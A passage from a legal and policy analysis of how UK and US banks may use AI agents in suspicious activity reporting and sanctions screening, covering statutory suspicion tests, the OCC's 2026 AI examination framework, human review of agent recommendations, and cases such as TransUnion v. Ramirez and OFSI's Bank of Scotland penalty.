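Prosecutions under section 330 have been rare. In *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021), the law firm Kingsley Napley suggested that more might follow, because new guidance allowed prosecutors to bring a charge even without enough evidence that any laundering took place.

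The US rule on bank SARs, 31 CFR 1020.320, also has an objective part, since it covers what a bank "has reason to suspect" as well as what it "knows" or "suspects". A bank can report a transaction on the ground that it has no apparent lawful purpose only if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

| | UK, sections 330 and 331 | US, 31 CFR 1020.320 |
|---|---|---|
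| Who must report | A person in the business, usually an employee or the nominated officer | The bank |
| Actual state of mind | Knows or suspects | Knows or suspects |
| Objective alternative | Has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting | Has reason to suspect |
| Minimum amount | None | $5,000, which can be the total of several transactions |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | 30 days after detecting the facts, or 60 if there is no suspect |

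The unwritten term that Supperstone found lets a bank hold a payment if it suspects money laundering, but he did not extend it to a bank that has only reasonable grounds for suspicion. If an agent found strong evidence that no human had yet considered, somebody at the bank might have a duty to report the customer while the bank still had a duty to pay. A bank could write a broader right to hold payments into its contracts, but this may not be reliable. HSBC's clauses limiting its liability were unenforceable because it had called no evidence that they were reasonable.

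### The case that a machine cannot suspect

The argument that Shah's lawyers sketched can be set out in five steps:

1. A bank has to report a customer only if it suspects something.
2. Suspecting something means thinking that there is a more than fanciful possibility of it.
3. Software does not think.
4. A bank can therefore suspect something only if a person there does.
5. If an agent handles a case and no person thinks about it, the bank suspects nothing and has nothing to report.

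The first step is wrong in both countries, because reasonable grounds or a reason to suspect can be enough to require a report. A bank therefore can't excuse a missing report just by showing that only its software had detected the crime. A UK bank that has held back a customer's money does need actual suspicion, so this reply doesn't help it.

The third step is more debatable. An agent can estimate the probability that Calder's deposits are structured, raise it when the wire arrives, and lower it if the owner produces invoices. This resembles what the Court of Appeal described in Da Silva, where a person forms a suspicion and may drop it after further thought. If suspicion is only a belief that responds to evidence in this way, an agent might have it.

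But a model can assign every customer some probability of money laundering, and somebody has to choose the figure at which that possibility counts as more than fanciful. If a bank with a million customers chose 1%, it might suspect tens of thousands of people whom no employee had considered. The person who chose the figure would have more effect on who came under suspicion than anyone who reviewed a case.

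A court would probably avoid the philosophical question of whether software can suspect, since the law attributes states of mind only to people and companies. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned more broadly that AI may cause harms for which no person is liable, and mentioned legal personality for AI systems as a radical option. Granting AI legal personality would be a very large change for the sake of SARs, when the objective test already covers most of the problem.

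The fourth step is also open to challenge, because courts already attribute knowledge to companies, which have no minds. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not file the reports required for large cash transactions, and a jury convicted it on 31 counts. The appeals court approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and another employee knew a different part, the bank knew both. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by dividing information among its staff.

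An agent that combines records from several departments actually brings together information that this court only treated as combined. But the court combined what people knew, and counting facts that exist only in a database would go further. Suspicion is also harder to combine than knowledge. If one employee knows about Calder's cash and another knows about the wire, together they know both facts, but that doesn't mean anyone has thought of money laundering. In Shah, Supperstone looked for one person who suspected, rather than combining what several people thought.

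Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with software more directly in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading company, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault in the exchange's systems, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine canceled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known about the mistake. No human at B2C2 was involved when the trades happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at what the programmer had known or expected from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not known of any mistake, and B2C2 won.

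This decision would probably work against a bank that wants to rely on its agent, even though it connects a program's actions to a human mind. The agent's developers have never heard of Calder Tile Imports, so they can't have suspected it. The majority also emphasized that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Developers can predict much less of what an agent built on a language model will conclude, so their state of mind is a poorer guide.

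Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. This is close to a reasonable grounds test. It would suit compliance agents better because nobody would have to decide whether the software, or a person behind it, had a particular state of mind, but it would not show that anyone actually suspected anything.

### A file that nobody reads

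Suppose an agent finishes Calder's file on 20 May, concludes that the deposits look like structuring, and puts the file in a queue, where nobody opens it until 1 July.

In the United States, the duty to report belongs to the bank, and the file is in the bank's system, so it would be hard to argue that the bank had no reason to suspect Calder just because its staff were busy. The deadline is less certain. Examiners count the 30 days from the review that finds the activity suspicious, but that guidance assumed a person would do the review. The bank had to file by 19 June, and is already late, if the agent's review counts, but it may have until 31 July if only a person's does. Counting from the agent's conclusion is safer.

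In the United Kingdom, a person commits the section 330 offence of failing to report only if the information came to them. An analyst who never opened the file could argue that it had not. A prosecutor might reply that the information reached the analyst when the file was in their queue, especially if they had avoided opening it.

The nominated officer may be even harder to prosecute. The offence in section 331 depends on a report under section 330, which describes such a report as one that somebody makes to the officer in the course of their employment. A software agent is not an employee, so a file it sends straight to the officer may not qualify. An officer who read the file would probably still have to report under section 330, like anyone else at the bank. But if nobody read it, perhaps nobody committed an offence, even though the bank held strong evidence of a crime. The regulator could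 still penalize the bank for weak controls.

This result is perverse, because an analyst who reads a file and negligently misses its significance risks prison, while people who never open a better file may be safe. The courts might well interpret the Act to prevent this, but they have not yet had to.

An amendment to section 330, in force since 2 February 2026, suggests that routine checks can trigger the duty. It exempts information that a bank obtains only by complying with an eligibility verification notice, which the government uses to check the accounts of welfare recipients. Parliament would have had little need for this exemption if such checks could never give a bank employee grounds for suspicion. Parliament made no similar exemption for what a bank's own agents find.

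A bank can avoid most of these problems by requiring a named person to open every file that an agent marks as suspicious, perhaps within five working days. Hiring enough staff to keep up with the agent would reduce the savings, but without this review the bank would accumulate evidence against its customers and do nothing about it.

### Suspecting on an agent's word

A nominated officer who approves an agent's report without opening the evidence may still suspect the customer in the legal sense. An officer who thinks, "The agent is usually right, so there is probably something here," believes there is a more than fanciful possibility, and under K Ltd the officer does not need reasonable grounds for that belief. Wigley counted his colleagues' suspicion among his reasons, although he agreed that he should not be influenced by it without knowing its basis.

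The UK test of actual suspicion is therefore a good reason to involve a person, but it gives little assurance that the person will do a substantive review. An officer who rubber-stamps a report can still satisfy the test, provided that the officer has some thought about the customer before approving it.

An officer who has no such suspicion puts the bank at risk, because a court may later ask about it. Wigley told the High Court that his office received about 10,000 internal reports a year, or around 40 each working day, and sent about 4,500 of them to SOCA. Shah's case was more memorable than most because of the amount of money, but Wigley still relied heavily on the records when he testified five years later. An officer who approved 40 of an agent's drafts in a day might remember none of them.

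If a customer sued, that officer would have a log showing a name, a time and the agent's reasons. A sentence the officer wrote on the day, explaining what in the file made them suspicious, would be much better evidence. It would also be hard to write without reading the file, unless the agent drafted it.

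## What US supervisors expect of human judgment: from the examination manual to the OCC's 2026 framework

Michael Wigley had to defend his suspicion to a judge. A BSA officer in the United States is much less likely to have to do so, because federal law protects banks from lawsuits over the SARs they file. The officer usually has to explain decisions to a bank examiner, who inspects the bank for a supervisor such as the OCC, reads a sample of its files and can press for changes. What examiners look for therefore strongly influences how much human judgment a bank keeps.

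Since 4 November, OCC examiners have had a guide to banks' use of AI, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Before that, they worked from an interagency manual written on the assumption that people would make the decisions, and from model guidance that does not cover agents.

### Examining the process rather than the decision

Under the FFIEC's manual, whoever makes the final decision on filing a SAR should have the authority to make it. If a committee decides, the bank should have a clear way to settle disagreements. Because the decision is subjective, examiners look mainly at the bank's decision-making process, though they may review individual decisions to test whether that process works.

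This makes sense when people do the work. Two competent officers could disagree about Calder. If examiners punished every decision they disliked, banks would protect themselves by reporting everyone.

The manual's protection from criticism works less well once an agent is part of the process. Suppose a bank's written procedure has an agent investigate each case and recommend an outcome, which the BSA officer approves or rejects within a day. The officer approves 40 recommendations not to file without opening any of the evidence. The bank has followed its process, so the protection seems to apply unless a missed report was significant or someone acted in bad faith. An examiner who wants to object has to show that the process itself is ineffective, which requires evidence of what the officer did before approving the recommendations.

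Such evidence is becoming scarcer. Under the manual, banks should document their SAR decisions, including the specific reason for filing or not filing. In its October 2025 answers, FinCEN told banks they have no duty to document a decision not to file. The OCC and the other federal banking agencies joined FinCEN in those answers, so the same agencies have endorsed both positions.

A bank can probably rely on the answers, which are newer and come from the bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. An examiner who criticized a bank only for a missing note would be contradicting their own agency. But a bank whose internal procedures still require a note should write it or change the procedures, because the manual's protection applies only to banks that follow their own process.

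The argument for dropping the notes was that they took up investigators' time. An agent can write the same note in seconds, so dropping the notes saves much less time at a bank that uses agents. But the agent's note records the agent's reasons. If the officer adds nothing, the file may contain a full page of analysis and no sign that a person thought about it. A bank could ask the officer to add one sentence in harder cases, such as when nobody has verified the customer's explanation. This would take perhaps a minute, and an examiner would learn more from it than from the agent's page.

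Examiners may also have less reason to look at how banks make these decisions. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards intended to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. It isn't obvious how this fits with the examination manual, which makes process the main thing to examine. An officer who approves drafts without reading them poses little visible financial risk until somebody discovers the crimes the bank missed, and by then the cost can be very large. TD Bank, for example, agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 over failures in its anti-money-laundering program.

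### The guidance that leaves agents out

Supervisors have long used "model" to mean software that turns data into estimates, such as a score for how unusual Calder's deposits are. In 2011 they began advising banks to validate their models, meaning that people who did not build a model should test whether it works.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that advice with guidance they describe as more risk-based (OCC, 2026). The OCC also withdrew older documents, including a 2021 statement that had told banks they could apply the principles of the model guidance flexibly to anti-money-laundering systems.

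In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) warns banks not to read this as permission, because examiners already ask banks of every size how they govern the systems the guidance leaves out. CIMCON sells software for managing such risks, so it benefits when banks worry about them. The agencies had promised to ask the public for information about AI but had given no timeline by 6 August.

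The guidance covers the scoring software that raised the alert about Calder's cash, because that software is a model. The footnote excludes an agent built on a language model that reads the alert and closes it after accepting the owner's explanation, although the agent has far more influence over whether the bank files a report. A bank that followed the guidance closely could therefore test the scoring software with great care and the agent hardly at all.

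In American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, one commentator tests whether a bank has filled this gap by asking if it could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. This is a good question, but a reserved decision needs someone who knows the case, and the person accountable for an agent may have no part in its cases. An executive who owns the alert-closing agent at Calder's bank answers for its performance across thousands of customers, and may never have heard of Calder.

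### What the OCC told its examiners

The OCC's guide covers ordinary banking software as well as the most capable agents. Its title can mislead because, under an executive order published in October 2026, federal documents use "super intelligence" (SI) for what they used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC considers the guide more relevant to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest.

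In May the OCC had warned that AI was making fraud and cyberattacks against banks easier, while noting that banks could use AI to defend themselves. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), correctly took this as a sign that guidance would follow.

The OCC groups the guide's sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The guide's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. When more is at stake, a bank may want to restrict what the agent does alone, supervise it more directly and arrange independent testing.

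To judge how risky a use is, the OCC suggests three factors:

- **Potential consequences:** what happens if the agent fails or someone misuses it.
- **Transfer of agency:** how much of the acting and deciding the bank has handed over.
- **Degree of human oversight:** how closely people supervise the agent.

The OCC deliberately left technical sophistication off this list. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. At Calder's bank, a short script that blocked every payment containing the word "Tavrin" could do more harm than a frontier model that summarized the file for an investigator.

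Section 2.2, on risk classification, has a longer list of considerations. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), they include whether the bank can reverse the decision, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is, how explainable the output is, and what the agent is allowed to do. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

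Section 2.3 covers human-in-the-loop controls, where a person approves each output or action, and human-on-the-loop controls, where a person watches with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may choose between them based on the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, and the reversibility and number of its actions.

"Practical ability" is the most useful phrase in the section. Suppose an agent queues 200 SARs a day for automatic filing, and one employee can stop any of them. Working eight hours without breaks, that employee has an average of 2.4 minutes per report. The employee has the authority to intervene but lacks the practical ability to do so for any report that takes ten minutes to understand.

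Oddly, this phrase applies to the looser form of control. The definition of human-in-the-loop mentions review and approval but not whether the reviewer could realistically say no. Examiners would do well to apply the same standard to both, since a BSA officer with 200 drafts to approve is in the same position as the employee who watches the queue.

The OCC also lists human control under two of its headings, control and oversight. A reviewer exercises control by stopping a bad report about Calder, whereas oversight would mean noticing that the agent has started to misread refunds in general. Someone who sees one case at a time may be good at the first and unable to do the second. Morrison Foerster note that monitoring may have to cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, and missing a money launderer is such an event.

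The guide is an example of the practice it describes, since the OCC disclosed in a footnote that it had prepared the text with the help of SI and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" it. The footnote doesn't identify the human or indicate how much they changed, so readers can't tell from it whether the review was substantive. Examiners reading a bank's SAR log will often have the same problem.

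### Why control should rise with consequence

The argument for basing the level of human control on the consequences of a mistake is that reviewers have limited time, and the bank should spend it where it prevents the most harm. In a hypothetical example, an agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a review costs the bank $30, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. Reviewing 100 cases costs $3,000 and prevents 0.8 mistakes on average, or $3,750 per prevented mistake.

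Whether the agent's decision is worth reviewing depends on the harm a mistake would do, even if the agent is equally accurate in each case. Mistakenly escalating an alert wastes an hour or two of an investigator's time, which doesn't justify a review. Mistakenly closing the account of a business with four employees can easily do more than $3,750 of damage, so a review is worthwhile.

The cost of preventing a mistake depends on the quality of the review. Using the same figures, if a tired reviewer catches only 20% of the mistakes, each prevented mistake costs $15,000. The bank still pays for every review, and may also relax its other controls because it believes that someone is checking.

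One reasonable objection to the principle is that it considers how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is. A more sophisticated agent may make far fewer mistakes, and a bank that ignored this would supervise its best software as closely as its worst. But sophistication also makes the remaining mistakes harder to see. If a crude program confuses two companies called Tavrin, the error is obvious, while an advanced agent may give a fluent explanation, with citations, of why they are the same company. So the OCC was probably right to leave sophistication out of the classification. A bank can still take accuracy into account, but it should measure it first rather than rely on the model's reputation.

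Another objection is that consequences depend on whether the bank looks at one decision or all of them. A single wrongly closed alert rarely matters much, but an agent can repeat the same mistake many times. The OCC's approach can deal with this because it classifies uses rather than individual decisions and lists operating volume among the considerations. But high volume raises the total harm, which is a reason for more control, and also makes approving each action impractical, which is a reason to have someone monitor the agent instead. A bank that wants to save money will find the second reason easier to accept.

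The third classification factor creates the most serious difficulty. If human oversight lowers the risk of a use, a bank can classify an agent that recommends SARs as moderate risk because the BSA officer approves every one. The bank might then use that rating to justify giving the officer only two minutes for each file. The classification was correct when the bank made it, but it no longer holds once the officer has too little time to provide the oversight it depends on.

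A bank can avoid this by classifying the use twice. It first rates the use as if nobody checked the agent's work, and uses that rating to decide how much review the agent needs. It then lowers the rating only if it has evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes. Risk managers already make a similar distinction between inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and residual risk, the risk that remains after them.

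### Calder's report under the framework

The OCC's guide ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into tiers by risk. The four decision tiers described earlier set out how much authority an agent has, so a bank that adopted both sets of tiers would normally give an agent less authority for higher-risk uses.

"SAR decision" is too broad a category here because an agent can contribute to one in several ways. The following table applies the three factors to four of those ways. The placements in the last column are judgments based on the factors, and the OCC has not ruled on any of them.

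| What the agent does | Potential consequences | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Decision tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the narrative after the officer has decided to file | An invented detail reaches the police | Small | The officer checks the draft against the file | 3 |
| Recommends whether to file | Suspicion of an innocent customer, or a missed crime | Moderate, since the recommendation frames the decision | The officer approves each outcome | 3 |
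| Files a SAR on a clear pattern of structured cash | The same as above, repeated if the rule is wrong | Large, but within a narrow permission | A person can stop the report for five days | 2 |
| Closes a full investigation without a SAR | A missed crime that nobody may notice | Large | People check a sample afterwards | Too high a risk for tier 1, so move to 3 |

The first two uses are in the same tier but need different kinds of review. The officer checks a draft narrative by comparing each statement with the records, but to check a recommendation, the officer also has to consider what the agent may have left out, such as the unexplained wire from Tavrin Marine Supply. Reviewing a recommendation should therefore take much longer.

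Most of the considerations in section 2.2 point to a high risk rating for the filing decision. The bank can amend a SAR but can't undo what investigators have already learned from it. The customer never learns of the report. The data is among the most confidential a bank holds. The person who reads the report also needs to understand why the bank was suspicious. The main argument for a lower rating is that a SAR doesn't freeze money or prove anything, and the police can ignore it.

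A bank is most likely to get the last row wrong, because filing seems more serious than not filing. If a bank reserved only decisions to file, it would assign its investigators to the decisions where others can most easily find an error.

The framework would be most useful to an examiner as a source of questions. In Calder's case, an examiner could ask what the agent had permission to do, what would have sent the case to a person, whether the officer saw the deposit records or only a summary, and how quickly the bank could have suspended the agent if its reports had started going wrong. Morrison Foerster lists most of these subjects among those a bank may document. None of the questions requires the examiner to decide whether Calder was structuring its deposits, so they fit the manual's emphasis on process.

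### Whether the law requires a person

US law does require human involvement in a few cases, so it is more than a matter of good practice.

The binding regulations require a bank to designate one or more individuals to coordinate and monitor its daily compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). An AI agent almost certainly can't fill this post. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be named as the inventor on a patent application because "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, which is also the word's usual meaning in other statutes. But coordinating and monitoring a program doesn't require deciding every case in it, so a BSA officer could meet this requirement while agents made many of the decisions, provided the officer really supervised them.

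The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 also requires that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a bank's anti-money-laundering program be performed by "persons in the United States" who are accessible to the Treasury and the bank's regulator.

The word "person" makes this a weaker rule against handing the program to software than it seems. In federal statutes the word normally includes corporations, so the bank itself is a person in the United States and could argue that it performs the duty when it runs an agent, much as it does when it runs monitoring software. The wording also fits a worry about location better than one about machines, since a bank that moved its compliance staff abroad would put them beyond the easy reach of US regulators. The provision is clear about who must answer for the program but much less clear about who, or what, may work on it.

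FinCEN's proposed program rule of April 2026 would build on this requirement by placing the BSA officer in the United States. It would also give banks credit for using AI effectively. These provisions are compatible because AI would be a tool for the officer, who would still be responsible.

Deciding what counts as effective is difficult. Time savings like FNBO's show only that an agent is fast. If FinCEN gave credit for speed, it would encourage banks to shorten human review, the easiest step to cut once an agent has done the research. A better measure would be how much suspicious activity the agent and its reviewers find together, compared with what the bank's staff found before. Few banks have published this comparison. The rule is still a proposal, so it creates no obligations, and a bank shouldn't redesign its reviews to earn credit that doesn't exist yet.

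### Requests to file reports automatically

Banks have wanted for some time to file the simplest SARs without human involvement, and the OCC's 2019 letter on structuring reports accepted one such plan. Congress went further in the 2020 Act, which requires the Treasury to set up streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing noncomplex reports, as long as the reports remain useful to law enforcement.

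The potential time savings are large. At FinCEN's average time per report, the SARs from 2022 would have taken about 8.7 million hours, or the full-time work of more than 4,000 people. Many structuring reports contain little beyond a list of deposits, and copying that list into a form doesn't take much judgment.

One objection is that structuring depends on the customer's motive. An automated system can easily count deposits, but to infer a motive it needs other evidence, such as a customer asking a teller about the reporting limit and then taking back part of the cash. Banks may file reports even when they have no duty to, so a system that ignored motive might be lawful, but it would report many restaurants and shops that just take in about $9,000 a week.

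Automation would also weaken a bank's incentive to limit its filings. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a report and almost nothing if it files an unnecessary one, so the labor each SAR requires is one of the few things that discourage overfiling. If filing takes almost no labor, a cautious bank will report every doubtful case. Investigators will then have more reports to search through, and more innocent customers will appear in a database they can't see.

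Defenders of automation can reply that investigators search SARs by computer and rarely read them in sequence. A short, accurate report within a day may be more useful to them than a polished one after a month. Criminals who use several banks would also be easier to spot if each bank reported small patterns promptly. These are good arguments, and they apply best to reports that assert very little.

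That suggests a bank could reasonably automate a report that states amounts, dates and branches, names the fact that suggested evasion, and carries a label showing that no person had reviewed it. The police would then know not to treat it as an investigator's opinion. If a report requires weighing an explanation or interpreting a payment like the Tavrin wire, a person should decide whether to send it. The OCC's three factors lead to much the same conclusion, because giving the system such narrow permission limits the transfer of agency, and the label limits the harm from a mistake.

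### Which of these texts bind a bank

Unlike statutes and regulations, supervisory guidance does not bind banks. Under a rule the federal banking agencies adopted in 2021, they may not base an enforcement action on a bank's failure to follow guidance. In November, the OCC said it does not expect banks to use its framework to assess their own AI and did not intend to set any enforceable standard, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

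The OCC supervises only national banks and federal savings associations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though most of the largest are national. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. So FNBO, a national bank, comes under the OCC's framework, while examiners at Amalgamated Bank, which has a New York charter, may use the states' guide.

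| Text | Force | What it means for human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act, as amended in 2020 | Binding | Persons in the United States must run the program |
| Program and SAR regulations | Binding | The bank must report, and must put an individual in charge of daily compliance |
| FFIEC examination manual | Instructions to examiners | The final decision maker should have authority and record reasons |
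| OCC letter on automated SARs, 2019 | The OCC's view of one bank's plan | Higher-risk cases should go to people |
| FinCEN's answers, October 2025 | Official interpretation | A bank need not record why it did not file |
| Model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Advice | None for agents, which are outside its scope |
| FinCEN's program rule, April 2026 | A proposal | The BSA officer would be in the United States, and effective use of AI would earn credit |
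| State examiners' guide, September 2026 | Advice to examiners | Examiners may ask how the bank controls its AI |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Advice to examiners | Human involvement may vary with consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume |

The binding rows do not require a person to approve each SAR or to read the file before approving it. Banks that reserve the decision for a person do so mostly by choice, perhaps because they expect examiners to ask about it.

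The advisory texts still matter because examiners can use them to find breaches of binding requirements. If an agent had mistakenly closed hundreds of alerts like Calder's unnoticed, the OCC couldn't penalize the bank for ignoring section 2.3 of the OCC's framework, but it could cite the bank for failing to report suspicious activity or for lacking the internal controls that the program regulation requires. Morrison Foerster wrote in its account of the compliance component that SI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

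New York's financial regulator goes further. Since 2018 it has required the board or a senior officer of each state-chartered bank to certify every year that the bank's transaction monitoring and sanctions screening comply with the state's rules. The signer doesn't have to review any particular customer, but if an agent decides which alerts become cases, an officer can't responsibly sign without knowing how often it closes alerts that should have become cases.

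## Confirming, blocking and reporting a true sanctions match: one false alarm and one miss

US examiners judge a SAR decision mainly by how the bank reached it. A good process is a much weaker defense in sanctions law, because liability is strict.

### How to confirm a match

OFAC's September 2026 advice on name hits has six steps:

1. Find out whose list produced the hit.
2. Find out whether the hit concerns a listed name or something else, such as a country under sanctions.
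3. Compare the full list entry with everything known about the party, and ask for documents if necessary.
4. If several details match and nothing rules the party out, treat the match as valid, then look for a license or exemption that permits the payment.
5. If there is none, decide whether to block the money or reject the payment.
6. Report the action to OFAC within 10 business days, and keep records.

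The third step, where Calder's bank cleared the $48,000 wire from Tavrin Marine Supply, takes the most judgment. OFAC suggests that a match is doubtful if only a first or last name agrees, and more likely if a person's name and birth date, or a company's name and location, both agree. By that test, the wire was a serious possible match until the company number showed that the sender was not the listed Tavrin Marine Services.

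The 2015 version of this advice was more mechanical, consisting mostly of yes-or-no questions. A bank could dismiss a hit if only one of two or more names matched. If it still saw several similarities after the last question, it called OFAC's hotline, an option that ended when OFAC stopped confirming matches. The new text doesn't require a person at the bank to decide these hard cases, but it suggests that staff consider asking a supervisor or the compliance department if they are unsure which list or sanctions program is involved.

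OFAC also wants complete records of how a bank investigated a possible match and decided whether it was valid, even when the bank dismissed the match. FinCEN doesn't require such a record when a bank decides not to file a SAR.

Some hits are hard to settle because the list entry gives little to compare. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 entries, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Some were for dead people and defunct companies, and others were for targets from more than 20 years ago with too little identifying information for effective screening. Neither an analyst nor an agent could have done much to settle a hit on that second group.

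### What confirmation sets off

A payment can be forbidden even when the company's name doesn't match any on the sanctions list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons own at least 50% of it in total, directly or indirectly. Two listed shareholders with 30% and 20% are enough. If a listed person owns half of a holding company that owns half of Tavrin Marine Supply, Tavrin is blocked, although multiplying the two shares gives only 25%.

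Calder's bank therefore couldn't rely on the company number alone. A listed company may own a subsidiary with a similar name and its own number, so the analyst also had to find out who owned the sender. Even an ownership figure below 50% may need further checks. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) discusses guidance on sham transactions that OFAC issued in 2026. If a listed person gave 2% of a company to a nephew just before the sanctions took effect, a bank would have to ask whether the gift was genuine, and name-matching software would never flag it.

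The bank's next step depends on what it finds:

| What the bank finds about the sender | What it does with the $48,000 |
|---|---|
| It is the listed company | Blocks it |
| The listed company owns at least half of it | Blocks it |
| No blocked party has an interest, but the deal involves a sanctioned country or sector | Rejects the payment |
| It is the listed company, but a license or exemption covers the payment | May process it |
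| It has no blocked owner and no other link to sanctions | May process it |

Rejecting a payment leaves the money with the sender, while blocking it keeps the money from both parties, possibly for years, because the bank may release it only with OFAC's authorization, usually a license. The bank must also include the blocked money in an annual report due by 30 September, and OFAC has warned that missing this deadline may lead to an enforcement referral.

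British banks also have to freeze funds and report. UK regulations forbid a bank to deal with the funds of a designated person, meaning someone on the UK list, or to make funds available to them, unless a license permits it. The ownership test is narrower in that it requires more than 50%, so exactly half isn't enough, but wider in that it also covers companies a designated person controls by other means. Banks report to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, as soon as practicable rather than within a fixed number of days.

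### A false alarm: TransUnion v. Ramirez

The best-known American case about a mistaken sanctions match involved TransUnion, a credit bureau rather than a bank. TransUnion sells reports on consumers to lenders and other businesses and can't freeze anyone's money. For an add-on called the OFAC Name Screen Alert, it had another company compare consumers' first and last names with OFAC's list. It used no other identifying data at the time, according to PastPaperHero's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez, 594 U.S. 413 (2021)*. If the names matched, TransUnion marked the person's credit report as a "potential match".

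In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he couldn't buy on credit because his name was on a "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021). His name was similar, but not identical, to a listed person's. He and his wife bought the car in her name.

TransUnion had reported only a potential match. At a bank, an analyst would have investigated the alert and might have cleared it just by comparing birth dates. The dealership had no analyst and treated the alert as a confirmed match.

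Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with these alerts in their files, claiming that TransUnion had broken a federal law requiring reasonable procedures to keep credit reports accurate. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four.

To sue for damages in a federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete harm. The Court found that 1,853 people, including Ramirez, had suffered one because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the other 6,332 had alerts only in TransUnion's internal files during the seven months that the lawsuit covered. The majority compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas dissented. TransUnion had mailed the people in the lawsuit letters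 calling them potential terrorists, and he thought it common sense that such a letter does harm. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) explains that the majority did not consider the improper format of those mailings a concrete injury either.

The majority drew its line close to the point where banks reserve the decision for a human investigator. An alert in a bank's records does a customer little harm until somebody acts on it, but confirming the match takes away the customer's money. The comparison is imperfect because a bank usually holds a payment while it investigates, and the delay can harm the customer even if the bank dismisses the alert.

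A customer whose money a bank wrongly blocked would clearly be harmed but might still recover nothing, because the main US sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects anyone who acts in good faith to comply with it from liability. A bank's lawyers therefore have much less reason to fear wrongly confirming a match than wrongly dismissing one.

### A miss: the Bank of Scotland penalty

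OFSI fined Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group, £160,000 for handling the money of a designated person. It published the penalty on 26 January 2026, and the customer was a former Russian politician with British and Russian nationality, according to K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026). The official notice, OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), gives the dates:

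| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 February | The customer opens an account at Halifax, a division of the bank, using a UK passport |
| 7 February | A separate screen for politicians raises an alert |
| 8 February | The bank processes the first forbidden payment |
| 20 February | Staff begin to review the alert, find that the customer is designated, and wrongly conclude that the UK has lifted the sanctions |
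| 24 February | The bank restricts the account after investigating a related one |
| 10 March | Lloyds notifies OFSI of a potential breach |

The name on the customer's passport differed from the one on the UK list. The forename had one changed character and one extra, the surname had one changed character, and the middle name was missing. An invented example with the same differences would be Dmitri Pavlovich Malaikin on the list and Dmytriy Malaykin on the passport. Such differences are common when people write Russian names in English, but the sanctions screen failed to match the two names and raised no alert.

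Lloyds already had the passport spelling on the commercial list it used to screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk. It had no commercial list for sanctions screening and didn't copy the spelling there, so the bank recognized the customer as a politician but missed the sanctions match.

The PEP alert then waited 13 days. The reviewer searched news coverage and found that the customer was designated, but thought that both the UK and the EU had lifted their sanctions, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions didn't explicitly tell PEP reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team, and the reviewer didn't pass this one on.

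The bank processed 24 payments totalling £77,383.39. Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February. The customer was able to open the account because the software failed, but most of the money came in after a person had found the correct match and dismissed it.

OFSI could penalize the bank without proving that anyone there knew about the breach, because Britain introduced strict liability for civil sanctions penalties in 2022. OFSI still treated the case as more serious because from 20 February the bank had information giving it reasonable cause to suspect a breach. OFSI would have charged £320,000 but halved the penalty because Lloyds had reported the payments promptly and voluntarily.

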